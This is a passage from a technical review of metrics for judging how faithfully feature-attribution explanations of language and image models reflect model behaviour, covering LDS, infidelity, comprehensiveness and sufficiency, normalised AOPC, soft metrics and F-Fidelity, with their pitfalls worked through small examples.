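Both measures require a prediction of the output itself, which many explanation methods do not give. To compare ContextCite with such methods, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which other researchers had introduced for tracing a model's outputs back to its training examples. For each random mask, they add up the scores $w$ of the sentences that the mask keeps. They then compare the order of these sums with the order of the real probabilities:

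$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\big(\{f(v_1),\dots,f(v_n)\},\ \{w^\top v_1,\dots,w^\top v_n\}\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the Spearman rank correlation. A score of 1 means that the sums put all the altered inputs in the right order, and a score near 0 means that they carry no information about the order. Multiplying all the scores by ten changes nothing, and neither does replacing probabilities with logits, because both leave the order intact.

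The relative sizes of the scores still matter. If three sentences have the scores 5, 3 and 1, the first outweighs the other two together. If the scores are 5, 4 and 3, the ranking of the sentences is the same, but the last two together outweigh the first. The two explanations therefore predict different orders for the altered inputs and can get different LDS values.

Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed, tests predictions of how much the output changes:

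$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^\top \Phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ holds the attribution scores and $I$ is a random change to subtract from the input $x$. With masks, $x$ is a row of ones and $I$ has a one for each unit to remove. The term $I^\top\Phi$ is then the sum of the removed units' scores, which should equal the drop in output. A lower value is better, and zero means the sum equals the drop for every change. An earlier metric measured the correlation between the same two quantities. Yeh and colleagues replaced the correlation with squared error, which is easier to optimise, and allowed any distribution of changes.

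They proved that the best explanation depends on the choice of $I$. It is the model's gradient if $I$ is a tiny change to one feature, the leave-one-out scores if $I$ removes one feature at a time, and the Shapley values if $I$ follows the Shapley weights. Leave-one-out scores therefore always get an infidelity of zero when the test removes one word at a time. A low infidelity is a strong result only if the test used different changes from those the explainer was built around.

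### Removing the units ranked highest

The most widely used removal tests for text come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. Let $r$ be the words that an explanation ranks highest, and $x \setminus r$ the text without them. With $f$ as the probability of the class that the model originally predicted,

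$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r).$$

High comprehensiveness is good because it means that removing the chosen words greatly lowers the predicted probability. It can be at most $f(x)$, when the probability falls to zero. Low sufficiency is good, despite its name, because it means the chosen words alone nearly restore the original output. A sufficiency of zero means they give the same output as the full text.

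Sufficiency can also be negative, if the model is more confident about the fragment than about the whole text. On questions about Wikipedia passages, the words LIME ranked highest had an average sufficiency of −0.154. Lower scores count as better, so this ranks above 0, the score for a fragment that perfectly restores the model's output. But it could equally be a sign that the model behaves oddly on fragments.

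Someone also has to decide how many words to remove. DeYoung and colleagues suggest the average number that people marked in the same dataset, or an average over several cut-offs, which they set at the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. This average is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[f(x) - f(x\setminus r_k)\big],$$

where $r_k$ holds the words up to the $k$-th of $L$ cut-offs, and $r_0$ is empty. A version for sufficiency averages $f(x) - f(r_k)$ instead.

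Averaging along a ranking came from image classification. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) altered the regions of a picture one by one, from most to least relevant, and then repeated the process in reverse order. With a good ranking, the output should drop quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, leaving a large area between the two curves. That area also depends on how the regions are altered and which output number is used, so a small area could result from either of these choices or from a poor ranking.

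In *Normalized AOPC* (2024), Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues define comprehensiveness as the average drop in probability as words are removed one at a time, from the highest-ranked to the lowest. Sufficiency is the same average with the words removed in reverse order, and lower values are better. They leave out the term for $k=0$, which is always zero, and this changes the scores. If removing the top-ranked word took the probability from 1 to 0 and it stayed there, the explanation would score 1 under their definition, but only 0.83 with five cut-offs and the extra zero. Even under a fixed definition, the best attainable AOPC depends on the model, so Edin and colleagues propose a normalised version.

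Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, plot the same kind of curve for images but measure the area under it. If $x_{(t)}$ is the picture after a share $t$ of its pixels has gone or arrived, the area is

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \int_0^1 f\big(x_{(t)}\big)\,dt.$$

The deletion test removes the most important pixels first, so the probability should fall quickly. The insertion test adds the most important pixels first to an empty picture, so the probability should rise quickly. A better explanation has a smaller area under the curve for deletion and a larger one for insertion, and a perfect explanation would have areas close to 0 and 1, respectively. The deletion area carries the same information as AOPC over all steps, since it equals $f(x)$ minus the average drop.

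Petsiuk and colleagues use a different removal operator for each test. For deletion they set pixels to a constant value, because a good classifier can fill in small blurred patches from their surroundings. For insertion they start from a blurred picture, because an oval patch of pixels on a plain canvas could look like a balloon, and the classifier might respond to the patch's shape instead of its content.

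*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because its test pictures stay close to the original, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary picture far from it. This is a good argument for the early part of the deletion curve, but by the end of the curve nothing of the original is left. The paper also reports that explanations concentrated on a few sharp regions score better on deletion, while those that spread importance more widely score better on insertion. An explainer can therefore do well on one test and poorly on the other because of how finely it divides a picture.

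For generated text, Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove the $k$ highest-scoring sentences from the documents and measure the drop in the log-probability of the original response. If $v_{\text{top-}k}$ is the mask that removes those sentences and $p(v)$ is the probability of the response under the mask $v$, then

$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(\mathbf{1}) - \log p(v_{\text{top-}k}),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the mask that keeps everything. Higher is better, and there is no upper limit. With $k=1$, leave-one-out always gets the best possible result, because it has already tried every sentence and ranks the one with the largest drop first. With larger $k$ it loses this guarantee, since two copies of the same fact may both have low leave-one-out scores.

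SPEX has no single ranking to work from, because a word can take part in several interactions. Kang and colleagues therefore have the surrogate $\hat f$ choose which $r$ of the $n$ units to remove:

$$\mathrm{Rem}(r) = \frac{|f(\mathbf{1}) - f(v^*)|}{|f(\mathbf{1})|}, \qquad v^* = \arg\max_{|v| = n-r} |\hat f(\mathbf{1}) - \hat f(v)|.$$

Here $|v|$ is the number of units that the mask keeps. A higher score is better, and because the formula uses absolute values, a rise in output counts as much as a fall. Dividing by the original output is risky with logits, because the logit is near 0 when the model is undecided (a logit of 0 means a probability of one half), so even a small change would produce an enormous score.

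### Removing words by degrees

All these removal tests either remove a word completely or keep it. Zhao and Aletras (2023) object in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* that this ignores most of what an explanation contains. If two explanations select the same two words but rank them differently, removing both words gives the explanations the same score. They also worry that text with whole words missing is unlike the model's training data.

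They start from normalised versions of the ERASER metrics, which compare each drop with the drop that occurs when every word vector is zero. Writing $x_0$ for that blank input, and assuming that its output is below $f(x)$, the definitions simplify to

$$\mathrm{NC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ f(x)-f(x\setminus r)\big)}{f(x)-f(x_0)}, \qquad \mathrm{NS} = 1 - \frac{\max\big(0,\ f(x)-f(r)\big)}{f(x)-f(x_0)}.$$

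Higher is now better for both normalised sufficiency (NS) and normalised comprehensiveness (NC). An NS of 1 means that the chosen words alone fully preserve the output. An NC of 1 means that removing those words damages the output as much as blanking the whole text, and NC can exceed 1 if the damage is greater.

The soft versions replace $r$ and $x \setminus r$ with a text in which every word is partly missing. A language model represents each word as a vector of numbers, $x_i$. Zhao and Aletras draw a random row of ones and zeros $e_i$ of the same length and multiply the two entry by entry:

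$$x_i' = x_i \odot e_i, \qquad e_i \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(q_i).$$

The probability $q_i$ of keeping each entry of a word's vector is the word's attribution score $a_i$ for soft sufficiency and $1-a_i$ for soft comprehensiveness. The score must lie between 0 and 1. A word with a score of 0.9 keeps about 90% of its vector's entries in the sufficiency test and about 10% in the comprehensiveness test.

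This method uses more of the explanation, but it requires access to the word vectors, so it does not work on a model that accepts only text. The altered input is also still artificial, because a vector with half its entries set to zero does not correspond to any real word. The grade also depends on the overall level of the scores. Halving them all leaves the ranking unchanged but makes the comprehensiveness test remove only half as much. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) deals with this by comparing explanations at a fixed retaining probability.

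To compare the soft and hard versions, Zhao and Aletras counted how often each metric rated a real explanation as more faithful than one with random scores. The soft version of comprehensiveness did so in 52.9% of cases and the hard version in 39.4%. The figures for sufficiency were 46.2% and 34.9%. The soft versions did better on average, but choosing at random would give 50%. Ties may partly explain the low figures, because they count as failures and both formulas set negative drops to zero. The comparison also assumes that real explanations are more faithful than random ones, and it included only attention and gradient methods, not surrogates.

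Huang and Chan also describe an adaptation of the soft metrics to models that generate text. It keeps or zeroes each word's whole vector at random, with the attribution score as the probability. Instead of the probability of one class, it compares the model's probabilities for every possible next token, using the Hellinger distance:

$$H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\Big[\sum_{j}\big(\sqrt{p_j}-\sqrt{q_j}\big)^2\Big]^{1/2}.$$

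This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common. Let $\Delta_0$ be the distance between the original distribution and the one for a fully blank input. Let $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$ be the distances after keeping or removing words according to their scores. Then

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0-\Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}.$$

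Higher scores are better for both Soft-NS and Soft-NC. A perfect Soft-NS is 1, but Soft-NC can again exceed 1. Because the distance covers the whole vocabulary, it also counts changes among tokens the model would not have chosen, which may not matter to someone asking why it chose a particular word.

The table lists the four choices for each metric in its original setting. Other researchers often keep a metric's name but change one of these choices.

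| Metric | Removal operator | Masks | Output number | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ (SPEX) | Mask token | Random | Logit, or log-probability of the original answer | Share of variation predicted |
| RMSE (ContextCite) | Deletion | Random | Logit | Typical error |
| LDS | Deletion | Random | Probability of the response | Rank correlation |
| Infidelity | Any change to the input | Chosen by the user | Any single output | Mean squared error of predicted drops |
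| Comprehensiveness | Deletion | Remove the top words | Class probability | Drop, or average drop |
| Sufficiency | Deletion | Keep only the top words | Class probability | Drop, or average drop |
| Deletion curve | Constant pixel value | Remove the top pixels step by step | Class probability | Area under the curve |
| Insertion curve | Blur | Add the top pixels step by step | Class probability | Area under the curve |
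| Top-$k$ drop | Deletion | Remove the top $k$ sentences | Log-probability of the response | Drop |
| Soft metrics | Zeroed parts of word vectors | Random, weighted by score | Class probability | Drop relative to a blank input |

### One explanation under several metrics

The "never fails" example shows how much these metrics can disagree. The classifier returns 0.9 with both words, 0.2 with only "never", 0.1 with only "fails" and 0.6 with neither. The linear surrogate gives "never" a weight of 0.2 and "fails" a weight of 0.1, so it ranks "never" first. For the same four inputs, in the same order, it predicts 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3.

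| Metric | Result | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ | 0.12 | 1 |
| RMSE | 0.30 | 0 |
| LDS | 0.40 | 1 |
| Infidelity, removing either word or both equally often | 0.24 | 0 |
| Comprehensiveness, removing "never" | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Sufficiency, keeping only "never" of the two | 0.70 | 0 |
| Comprehensiveness, removing both | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The low $R^2$ comes from the interaction between the two words. Every prediction is off by 0.3, so the squared errors add up to 0.36, compared with a total variation of 0.41. Least squares gives the highest $R^2$ that any linear surrogate can reach on these masks. Even 0.12 overstates how well the surrogate predicts the model, because it was fitted to all four outputs. A linear surrogate fitted to any three of them would miss the fourth by 1.2.

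The rank correlation is somewhat better because the surrogate correctly ranks the full sentence first. Its main mistake is on the sentence without either word, which it ranks last but the classifier ranks second.

Comprehensiveness is high because the metric uses the surrogate only to choose which word to remove. The surrogate picks "never", and removing it lowers the output by 0.8, slightly more than the 0.7 for removing "fails". The surrogate predicted a fall of only 0.2, but that error doesn't affect the score. The exact formula from the previous section, which includes the interaction, also picks "never" and gets the same score of 0.8, even though its $R^2$ is 1 and the linear surrogate's is 0.12.

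Sufficiency is poor because the classifier needs both halves of the double negative, so no single word can restore the output. Keeping only "fails" would lose 0.8, compared with 0.7 for "never", so the surrogate picked the better word by this measure too.

Removing both words lowers the output by only 0.3, because what remains is an ordinary positive sentence. The result is the same for every explanation, since there are only two words to remove. This is the only drop the surrogate predicts correctly, and it does so only because its predictions for the full sentence and for the sentence without the two words are both 0.3 too low, so the errors cancel.

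Infidelity depends on how often the test removes one word or both. If all three removals are equally common, the surrogate's infidelity (its mean squared error) is 0.24, because its weights are off by 0.6 on each single-word drop and match the joint drop. Leave-one-out scores of 0.8 and 0.7 match the single-word drops but overstate the joint drop by 1.2, so their infidelity is 0.48. If the test never removes both words, leave-one-out has a perfect infidelity of 0 and the surrogate has 0.36.

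### What a metric requires from an explanation

$R^2$ and RMSE apply only to a full surrogate that predicts the output on the right scale and includes an intercept. Infidelity needs no intercept, but the scores must be in the units of the output. LDS requires only that the sums of the scores put the altered inputs in the right order. The soft metrics need scores between 0 and 1, so most explanations have to be rescaled, and the choice of rescaling affects the result. Comprehensiveness, sufficiency, the deletion and insertion curves and the top-$k$ drop need only a ranking.

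Gradient and attention methods produce scores but don't predict the output, so researchers usually compare them with surrogates using rankings or LDS. DeYoung and colleagues used comprehensiveness and sufficiency to compare LIME with gradients and attention weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the top-$k$ drop and LDS to compare ContextCite with attention weights, gradient norms and leave-one-out.

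LDS penalizes some of these methods more than a removal test does. Attention weights and gradient norms are never negative, so they cannot indicate that a sentence made the response less likely. If the documents contain such a sentence, the summed scores will be too high for every mask that keeps it. A test that removes only the few highest-scoring sentences may never remove this one, so it can miss the error.

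Scores based on rankings allow the widest comparison, but they ignore how well a surrogate predicts the size of a change in the output or describes an interaction. Reporting both $R^2$ on random masks and a removal test therefore makes sense for a surrogate, even if the competing methods can be scored only on the removal test.

### Stability and agreement with people

Papers often report two further properties next to these metrics, and neither is a measure of faithfulness. One is stability. Yeh and colleagues define the max-sensitivity of an explanation as the largest change in its scores when the input moves by at most a distance $r$:

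$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\Phi, f, x, r) = \max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\ \|\Phi(f,y)-\Phi(f,x)\|.$$

Lower sensitivity is better, but an explanation that is the same for every input scores zero, so Yeh and colleagues recommend lowering sensitivity only in moderation. When they averaged explanations over inputs close to the original, both sensitivity and infidelity improved in most cases. Too much averaging would produce a constant explanation.

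The other property is plausibility, which is measured by agreement with people. DeYoung and colleagues compare an explanation's words with those that people marked as evidence. One of their scores counts a passage as a match if the words it shares with a marked passage are more than half of the words the two cover together. Another, the area under the precision–recall curve, is high if the marked words tend to have the highest attribution scores. Kang and colleagues take the top interactions for a question and compute the average share of their sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. For pictures, Petsiuk and colleagues use the pointing game, which checks whether the most important pixel lies inside a box that a person drew around the object. They note that a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road, and an explanation that correctly pointed to the road would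 fail this check.

In ERASER's results on film reviews, the most plausible method was not the most faithful. Attention weights agreed best with the words that people had marked, scoring 0.417 on the precision–recall measure. LIME scored 0.280, barely above the 0.259 for a random ranking. But LIME had the highest comprehensiveness, at 0.187, compared with 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for the random ranking. There is no fixed trade-off between plausibility and faithfulness, since on a fact-checking dataset LIME came first on both.

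## When a faithfulness score misleads

In ERASER's tests on film reviews, deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's output more than deleting the words with the most attention. That does not prove that LIME's explanations were more faithful. The model may have reacted to the broken text rather than to the missing evidence, and attention might have scored higher with a different choice of altered reviews. LIME's score of 0.187 is also hard to judge without knowing the best possible score. LIME may also have had an advantage because it works by deleting words, as the test does.

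### A score holds for one neighbourhood

In the "never fails" example, the leave-one-out scores had an infidelity of zero, the best possible value, when the test removed one word at a time. When the test also removed both words together, their infidelity was worse than the linear surrogate's.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* proves that no surrogate can escape this problem if its family is too simple to express the model. Let $\ell(f,g,x)$ be the loss of the surrogate $g$ on the input $x$. The distance between the model $f$ and the family $G$ is the largest loss of the best surrogate in the family:

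$$d(f, G) = \min_{g \in G}\ \max_{x}\ \ell(f, g, x).$$

The "no free lunch" theorem starts with an explanation $g^*$ whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ throughout one neighbourhood. However small $\epsilon$ is, there is always another neighbourhood in which the largest loss of $g^*$ is at least $d(f,G)$. The proof constructs it:

1. Find the input $x_{\text{adv}}$ on which $g^*$ has its largest loss.
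2. Draw altered inputs from the straight line between the explained input and $x_{\text{adv}}$, so that the new neighbourhood includes $x_{\text{adv}}$.
3. Compare the loss at $x_{\text{adv}}$ with $d(f,G)$. Every surrogate in $G$ has a largest loss of at least $d(f,G)$, so $g^*$ does too.

In the "never fails" example, $d$ is 0.3 if the loss is the absolute error. The interaction between the two words is 1.2, and a linear surrogate can do no better than spread that misfit evenly over the four masks.

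The theorem limits surrogates less than its name suggests. The proof constructs the second neighbourhood to include the worst input, which may be very different from the explained one. The bound also applies to the largest loss, so the average loss in the same neighbourhood may be small. If the model is linear, $d$ is zero and one surrogate can be right everywhere. Once a user has chosen a neighbourhood, some surrogate is best for it. But the theorem does mean that a simple surrogate of a complex model can't be called faithful without specifying the inputs.

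An experiment in the same paper shows that the choice can change which method scores best. The experiment covered explanations of 100 predictions by a small neural network that estimates life expectancy from 20 numbers about a country. The test altered the features that each explanation ranked lowest, so the output should change little if the explanation is good. When the test set these features to zero, the best methods included LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion. When it added random noise, the best were plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. These 2022 results come from small networks and tables of numbers. Adding a little noise to a number has no direct equivalent for a word, but tests on text still differ in how many words they remove and what they replace them with.

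The paper also describes functions that depend on a feature even though masking it leaves the output unchanged. In a simplified version, the output is $\sin(\pi x)$, the explained input is $x = 1$, and masking sets $x$ to 0. The output is zero in both cases, so the feature scores zero and the surrogate predicts every masked output perfectly. But moving $x$ from 1 to 0.5 would raise the output from 0 to 1.

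A surrogate can fit the samples it was trained on well and still fail on others from the same neighbourhood. According to the paper, implementations of LIME do not hold back samples to check for this.

### What a single explanation reveals

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) examines what someone can conclude about a model from its explanation alone.

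Suppose a user knows that the model $f$ belongs to some class of functions $\mathcal{F}$, such as decision trees. Seeing the output $f(x_0)$ rules out every function with a different output at $x_0$ and leaves the set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. Seeing the explanation as well rules out every function with a different explanation and leaves $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if

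$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}).$$

Here $R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how flexible a set of functions is:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\sigma}\Big[\sup_{g\in\mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\, g(x_i)\Big].$$

It measures how closely the best function in the set can match random labels $\sigma_i$ of +1 or −1 on $n$ random inputs $x_i$. If the functions that remain after the user has seen the explanation can match random labels just as well, the explanation has not reduced the set's flexibility.

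This definition separates being informative from being faithful. An "explanation" that simply repeats the output $f(x_0)$ is perfectly faithful but reveals nothing new. The paper has a series of results and no single main theorem. Most of them have the same form, in which an explanation is uninformative for a rich class of functions and informative for a restricted one:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
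|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | A function whose gradient is bounded and changes slowly |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth |
| Rule with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth |
| One input with a different label | A decision tree of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth |

The results for SHAP assume continuous features and outputs between −1 and 1. SHAP values at $x_0$ depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for points that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. Randomly drawn points almost never share an exact value with $x_0$. A deep tree can therefore give each sampled point its own tiny region, match any labels there, and still produce the required SHAP values. A tree of limited depth has too few regions to do this once $n$ is large enough, so the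 SHAP values begin to restrict it.

SHAP can be correct but uninformative. If a model is a sum of single-feature functions, SHAP recovers how far each feature's contribution is from its average. But if those functions can be arbitrarily deep trees, the contributions at one point give no information about the model's behavior at others.

An explanation can become informative if the developer guarantees that the model is simple in the relevant sense, or if the explanation includes a guarantee about a whole region. For example, a gradient is informative for functions with bounded gradients if the developer also guarantees that the gradient changes slowly within a stated distance of $x_0$. A rule that holds without exception for every input it covers is informative even for trees of unlimited depth. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that today's local explanations, which lack such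 guarantees, could be appropriate for audits or regulation.

The proof for SHAP does not carry over to the masks of a single text, because there are only finitely many masks and random ones often share values. Shapley values are always informative here. They add up to the difference between the outputs for the full and the empty text, so a user who knows the output for the full text can work out the output for the empty one and rule out every function that gives a different output there. This holds even if the class contains all possible functions of the masks. But for a sentence of 30 words, a uniformly drawn mask is empty only about once in a billion draws, so the explanation counts as informative while revealing almost nothing about the outputs for other masks. The definition only distinguishes some information from none, and Günther and colleagues say that measuring the amount is the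 obvious next step.

### When removal damages the input

All the metrics in the previous section rely on the model's outputs for altered inputs. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that these inputs should resemble those the model was trained on. Otherwise, a drop in the output may reflect damage to the text and be weak evidence that the missing words were important.

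Suppose a classifier learned only from complete reviews and returns 0.5 for any text of fewer than four words. If it returns 0.9 for a full review, every explanation gets a sufficiency of 0.4 when only its top three words are kept. The score reflects how the classifier handles short texts, so it does not distinguish a good explanation from a bad one.

Comparing each explanation with a random ranking of the same words removes part of this effect, since random removal damages the text too. But the damage depends on which words are removed. Deleting "was" leaves a less natural sentence than deleting an adjective, so an explanation that favours grammatical words could beat the random ranking just because removing those words damages the text more. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) reports that a common removal metric sometimes rated completely random explainers above ones that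 agreed with the known correct answer. A model may also behave differently on an explainer's queries than on real inputs, and a test that uses similar queries will not reveal the difference.

An early fix, ROAR (Remove and Retrain), removes from the training data the parts that an explanation ranks highest, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy falls. The new model is accustomed to incomplete inputs, but the pattern of gaps can reveal the correct label. If an explainer always ranks the third word highest in negative reviews and the fifth word highest in positive ones, the new model can learn to classify reviews by the position of the gap. Accuracy then stays high even if all the real evidence was removed. ROAR also requires training a separate model for every explainer.

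Zheng and colleagues avoid this leak by making the training masks independent of any explanation. Their method, F-Fidelity, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on examples with random parts missing, up to a share $\beta$ of each input.
2. Take the $s$ elements of an input that the explanation ranks highest and remove a random selection of them.
3. Repeat the random removal and measure how much less often the copy gives the correct answer.

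The method limits how much it removes in the second step, so that no test input has more missing than the training inputs did. For an input of $N$ elements, the share of the top $s$ that it removes is

$$\alpha = \min\Big(\alpha_0,\ \frac{\beta N}{s}\Big),$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the share the user would like to remove. For a text of 200 words with $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 20 words. If the explanation consists of 50 words and the user wants to remove half of them, F-Fidelity removes 20 instead of 25. A second score removes low-ranked elements in the same way, and there a good explanation should cause only a small fall in accuracy.

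The method uses one fine-tuned copy for all explainers, so it takes less compute than ROAR. However, the test inputs match the training inputs only in the number of missing words. Removing 20 of the 200 words at random, as in training, would take about five of the top 50, but the test takes all 20 from the top 50. The copy will rarely have been trained on inputs missing so much of the important evidence.

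The test also measures the fine-tuned copy, which may behave differently from the original model. Fine-tuning on incomplete texts encourages a model to use several clues, because any one of them may be missing. If the original relied on a single word and the copy learned to use two, removing that word would affect the copy less. An explanation that correctly describes the original could then get a poor score.

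Training the original model with masks from the start avoids this mismatch. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) proposes masked fine-tuning, which leaves half of each batch intact and masks between 0% and 100% of the words in the other half. People use the resulting model itself, so the explanations and the faithfulness tests apply to the same model.

The paper checked the result by masking the whole input. A model that receives no information can do no better than always guessing the most common class. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than that, which is clear evidence that fully masked inputs were unfamiliar to them. Masked fine-tuning solved the problem, but it took roughly twice as many passes through the training data and was unstable on two of the datasets. The check covers only fully masked inputs, since nobody knows how accurate a model should be when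 half of the words are missing.

These repairs require control over training, so someone who can only query a commercial model cannot use them. A third approach leaves the model unchanged and makes the altered inputs more realistic. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) apply it to images in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, using a diffusion model to fill the removed regions with content that fits the surroundings. They report that the resulting judgements differ significantly from those of standard insertion and deletion tests, and they consider the new judgements more reliable.

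A realistic filling can restore what the test removed, as infill by a language model can. If the test removes a dog's head from an image, a good diffusion model will probably draw another, and the head will seem unimportant even if the classifier relied on it.

### Comparing scores from different models

Another problem arises when researchers compare explanations of different models. AOPC is the average drop in output as the words disappear one by one, and Edin and colleagues show that its best possible value depends on the model. They illustrate this with four small functions of four features, each of which is 1 if present and 0 if removed:

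$$\begin{aligned}
f_1 &= 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4\\
f_2 &= 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4\\
f_3 &= 0.7\,(x_1 \text{ or } x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \text{ or } x_4)\\
f_4 &= 0.7\,(x_1 \text{ and } x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \text{ and } x_4)
\end{aligned}$$

All four return 1.0 when every feature is present. For $f_1$, the correct ranking is $x_4$, $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_3$. Removing the features in that order gives drops from 1.0 of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. For $f_2$, the correct ranking gives drops of 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. Both rankings are perfectly faithful, but the score is higher for $f_2$ because it depends mostly on one feature.

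Interactions between features also affect the score. Removing one of two features joined by "or" changes nothing, so the output of $f_3$ doesn't fall at the first removal, even in the best order. Removing one of two features joined by "and" has the same effect as removing both, so the output of $f_4$ falls quickly in any order.

Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score by the lowest and highest values that any order of removal can produce for that model and input:

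$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}.$$

The same raw score can then mean very different things:

| Model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC | Normalised value of a raw score of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| $f_2$ | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| $f_3$ | 0.325 | 0.60 | Out of reach |
| $f_4$ | 0.65 | 0.925 | 0.18 |

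Real models differed just as much. On short restaurant and business reviews, the highest possible AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another. A raw score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first model but far below it for the second.

Edin and colleagues then tested eight explanation methods on twelve models and five datasets of longer texts. They compared the rankings before and after normalisation using Kendall correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same. For rankings of models, the correlation ranged from 0.25 on news articles to 0.93 on film reviews when the measure was comprehensiveness, and from 0.43 to 1.0 when it was sufficiency. Rankings of explanation methods on the same model changed much less, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.99.

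For one model and one input, normalisation subtracts one number from every method's AOPC score and divides the result by another, so the order of the methods cannot change. The order can change only in the average over many inputs, because the two numbers depend on each input's score limits. Normalisation is therefore usually unnecessary for deciding whether LIME or attention explains a given model better, but it is needed to support a claim that a new training method makes models easier to explain faithfully. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compared raw AOPC scores across models.

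Normalisation takes a lot of computation because it requires finding the best and worst orders in which to remove the words, and twelve words can be removed in 479 million orders. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds up an order word by word and keeps only the $B$ most promising partial orders at each step. This takes about $BN^2$ model runs for $N$ words. A beam of 5 was enough for most datasets, but the news articles required a beam of 1,000. With 100 words and a beam of 5, the search takes about 50,000 runs for one input, more than twice as many as SPEX uses to explain an input of that length. The search took around a minute with BERT on a fast graphics processor. If it misses the true limits, the normalised scores are wrong and can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

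The twelve models were versions of BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which are all small and old, so their limits are mainly of historical interest. The argument from the four small functions does not depend on the type of model, and it extends to other metrics such as $R^2$. No linear surrogate can reach an $R^2$ above 0.12 in the "never fails" example, while one can reach 1 if the model adds up the effects of words. One model may therefore have a lower $R^2$ than another because it is harder to describe with a linear surrogate, even if the explainer found the best possible surrogate.

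Normalisation does not remove the other faults. On the longer reviews, the best method had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same data. Edin and colleagues suspect that the explanation methods' assumptions fit RoBERTa less well, but have not tested this. The scores may also differ because the two models react differently to masked words.

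### When a test resembles the explainer

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, repeat other critics' more basic objection that removal tests mainly measure how similar an explanation method is to the metric, and assume that the metric is right. The clearest case is the top-$k$ drop with $k=1$, where leave-one-out always gets the best score.

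Normalised AOPC involves a search for the word order with the best score. That order is itself a ranking of the words, so it could serve as an explanation, and its normalised score would be 1, the maximum. This would not be independent evidence of faithfulness, because the search used the score to choose the ranking.

$R^2$ can also mislead when it weights masks differently from the method being scored. Butler and colleagues left SHAP out of their comparison of explanation methods because, they say, Kang and colleagues had shown it to be much less faithful than the LASSO, with an $R^2$ below 0. But both teams weight every mask equally when they measure $R^2$, while SHAP uses the Shapley weights and must match the model's output exactly on the full and the empty input.

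A small example shows that this difference alone can make $R^2$ negative. Suppose four sentences of a document state the same fact, and the model outputs 1 if at least one of them is present and 0 otherwise. By symmetry, each sentence has a Shapley value of 0.25. If two of the four sentences remain, the Shapley surrogate predicts 0.5, but the model still outputs 1. The table compares this surrogate with two others, using exact values and all masks:

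| Surrogate | Intercept | Score of each sentence | $R^2$ with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0 | 0.25 | −3.27 |
| Shapley values with the best intercept | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Least squares on equally weighted masks | 0.69 | 0.125 | 0.27 |

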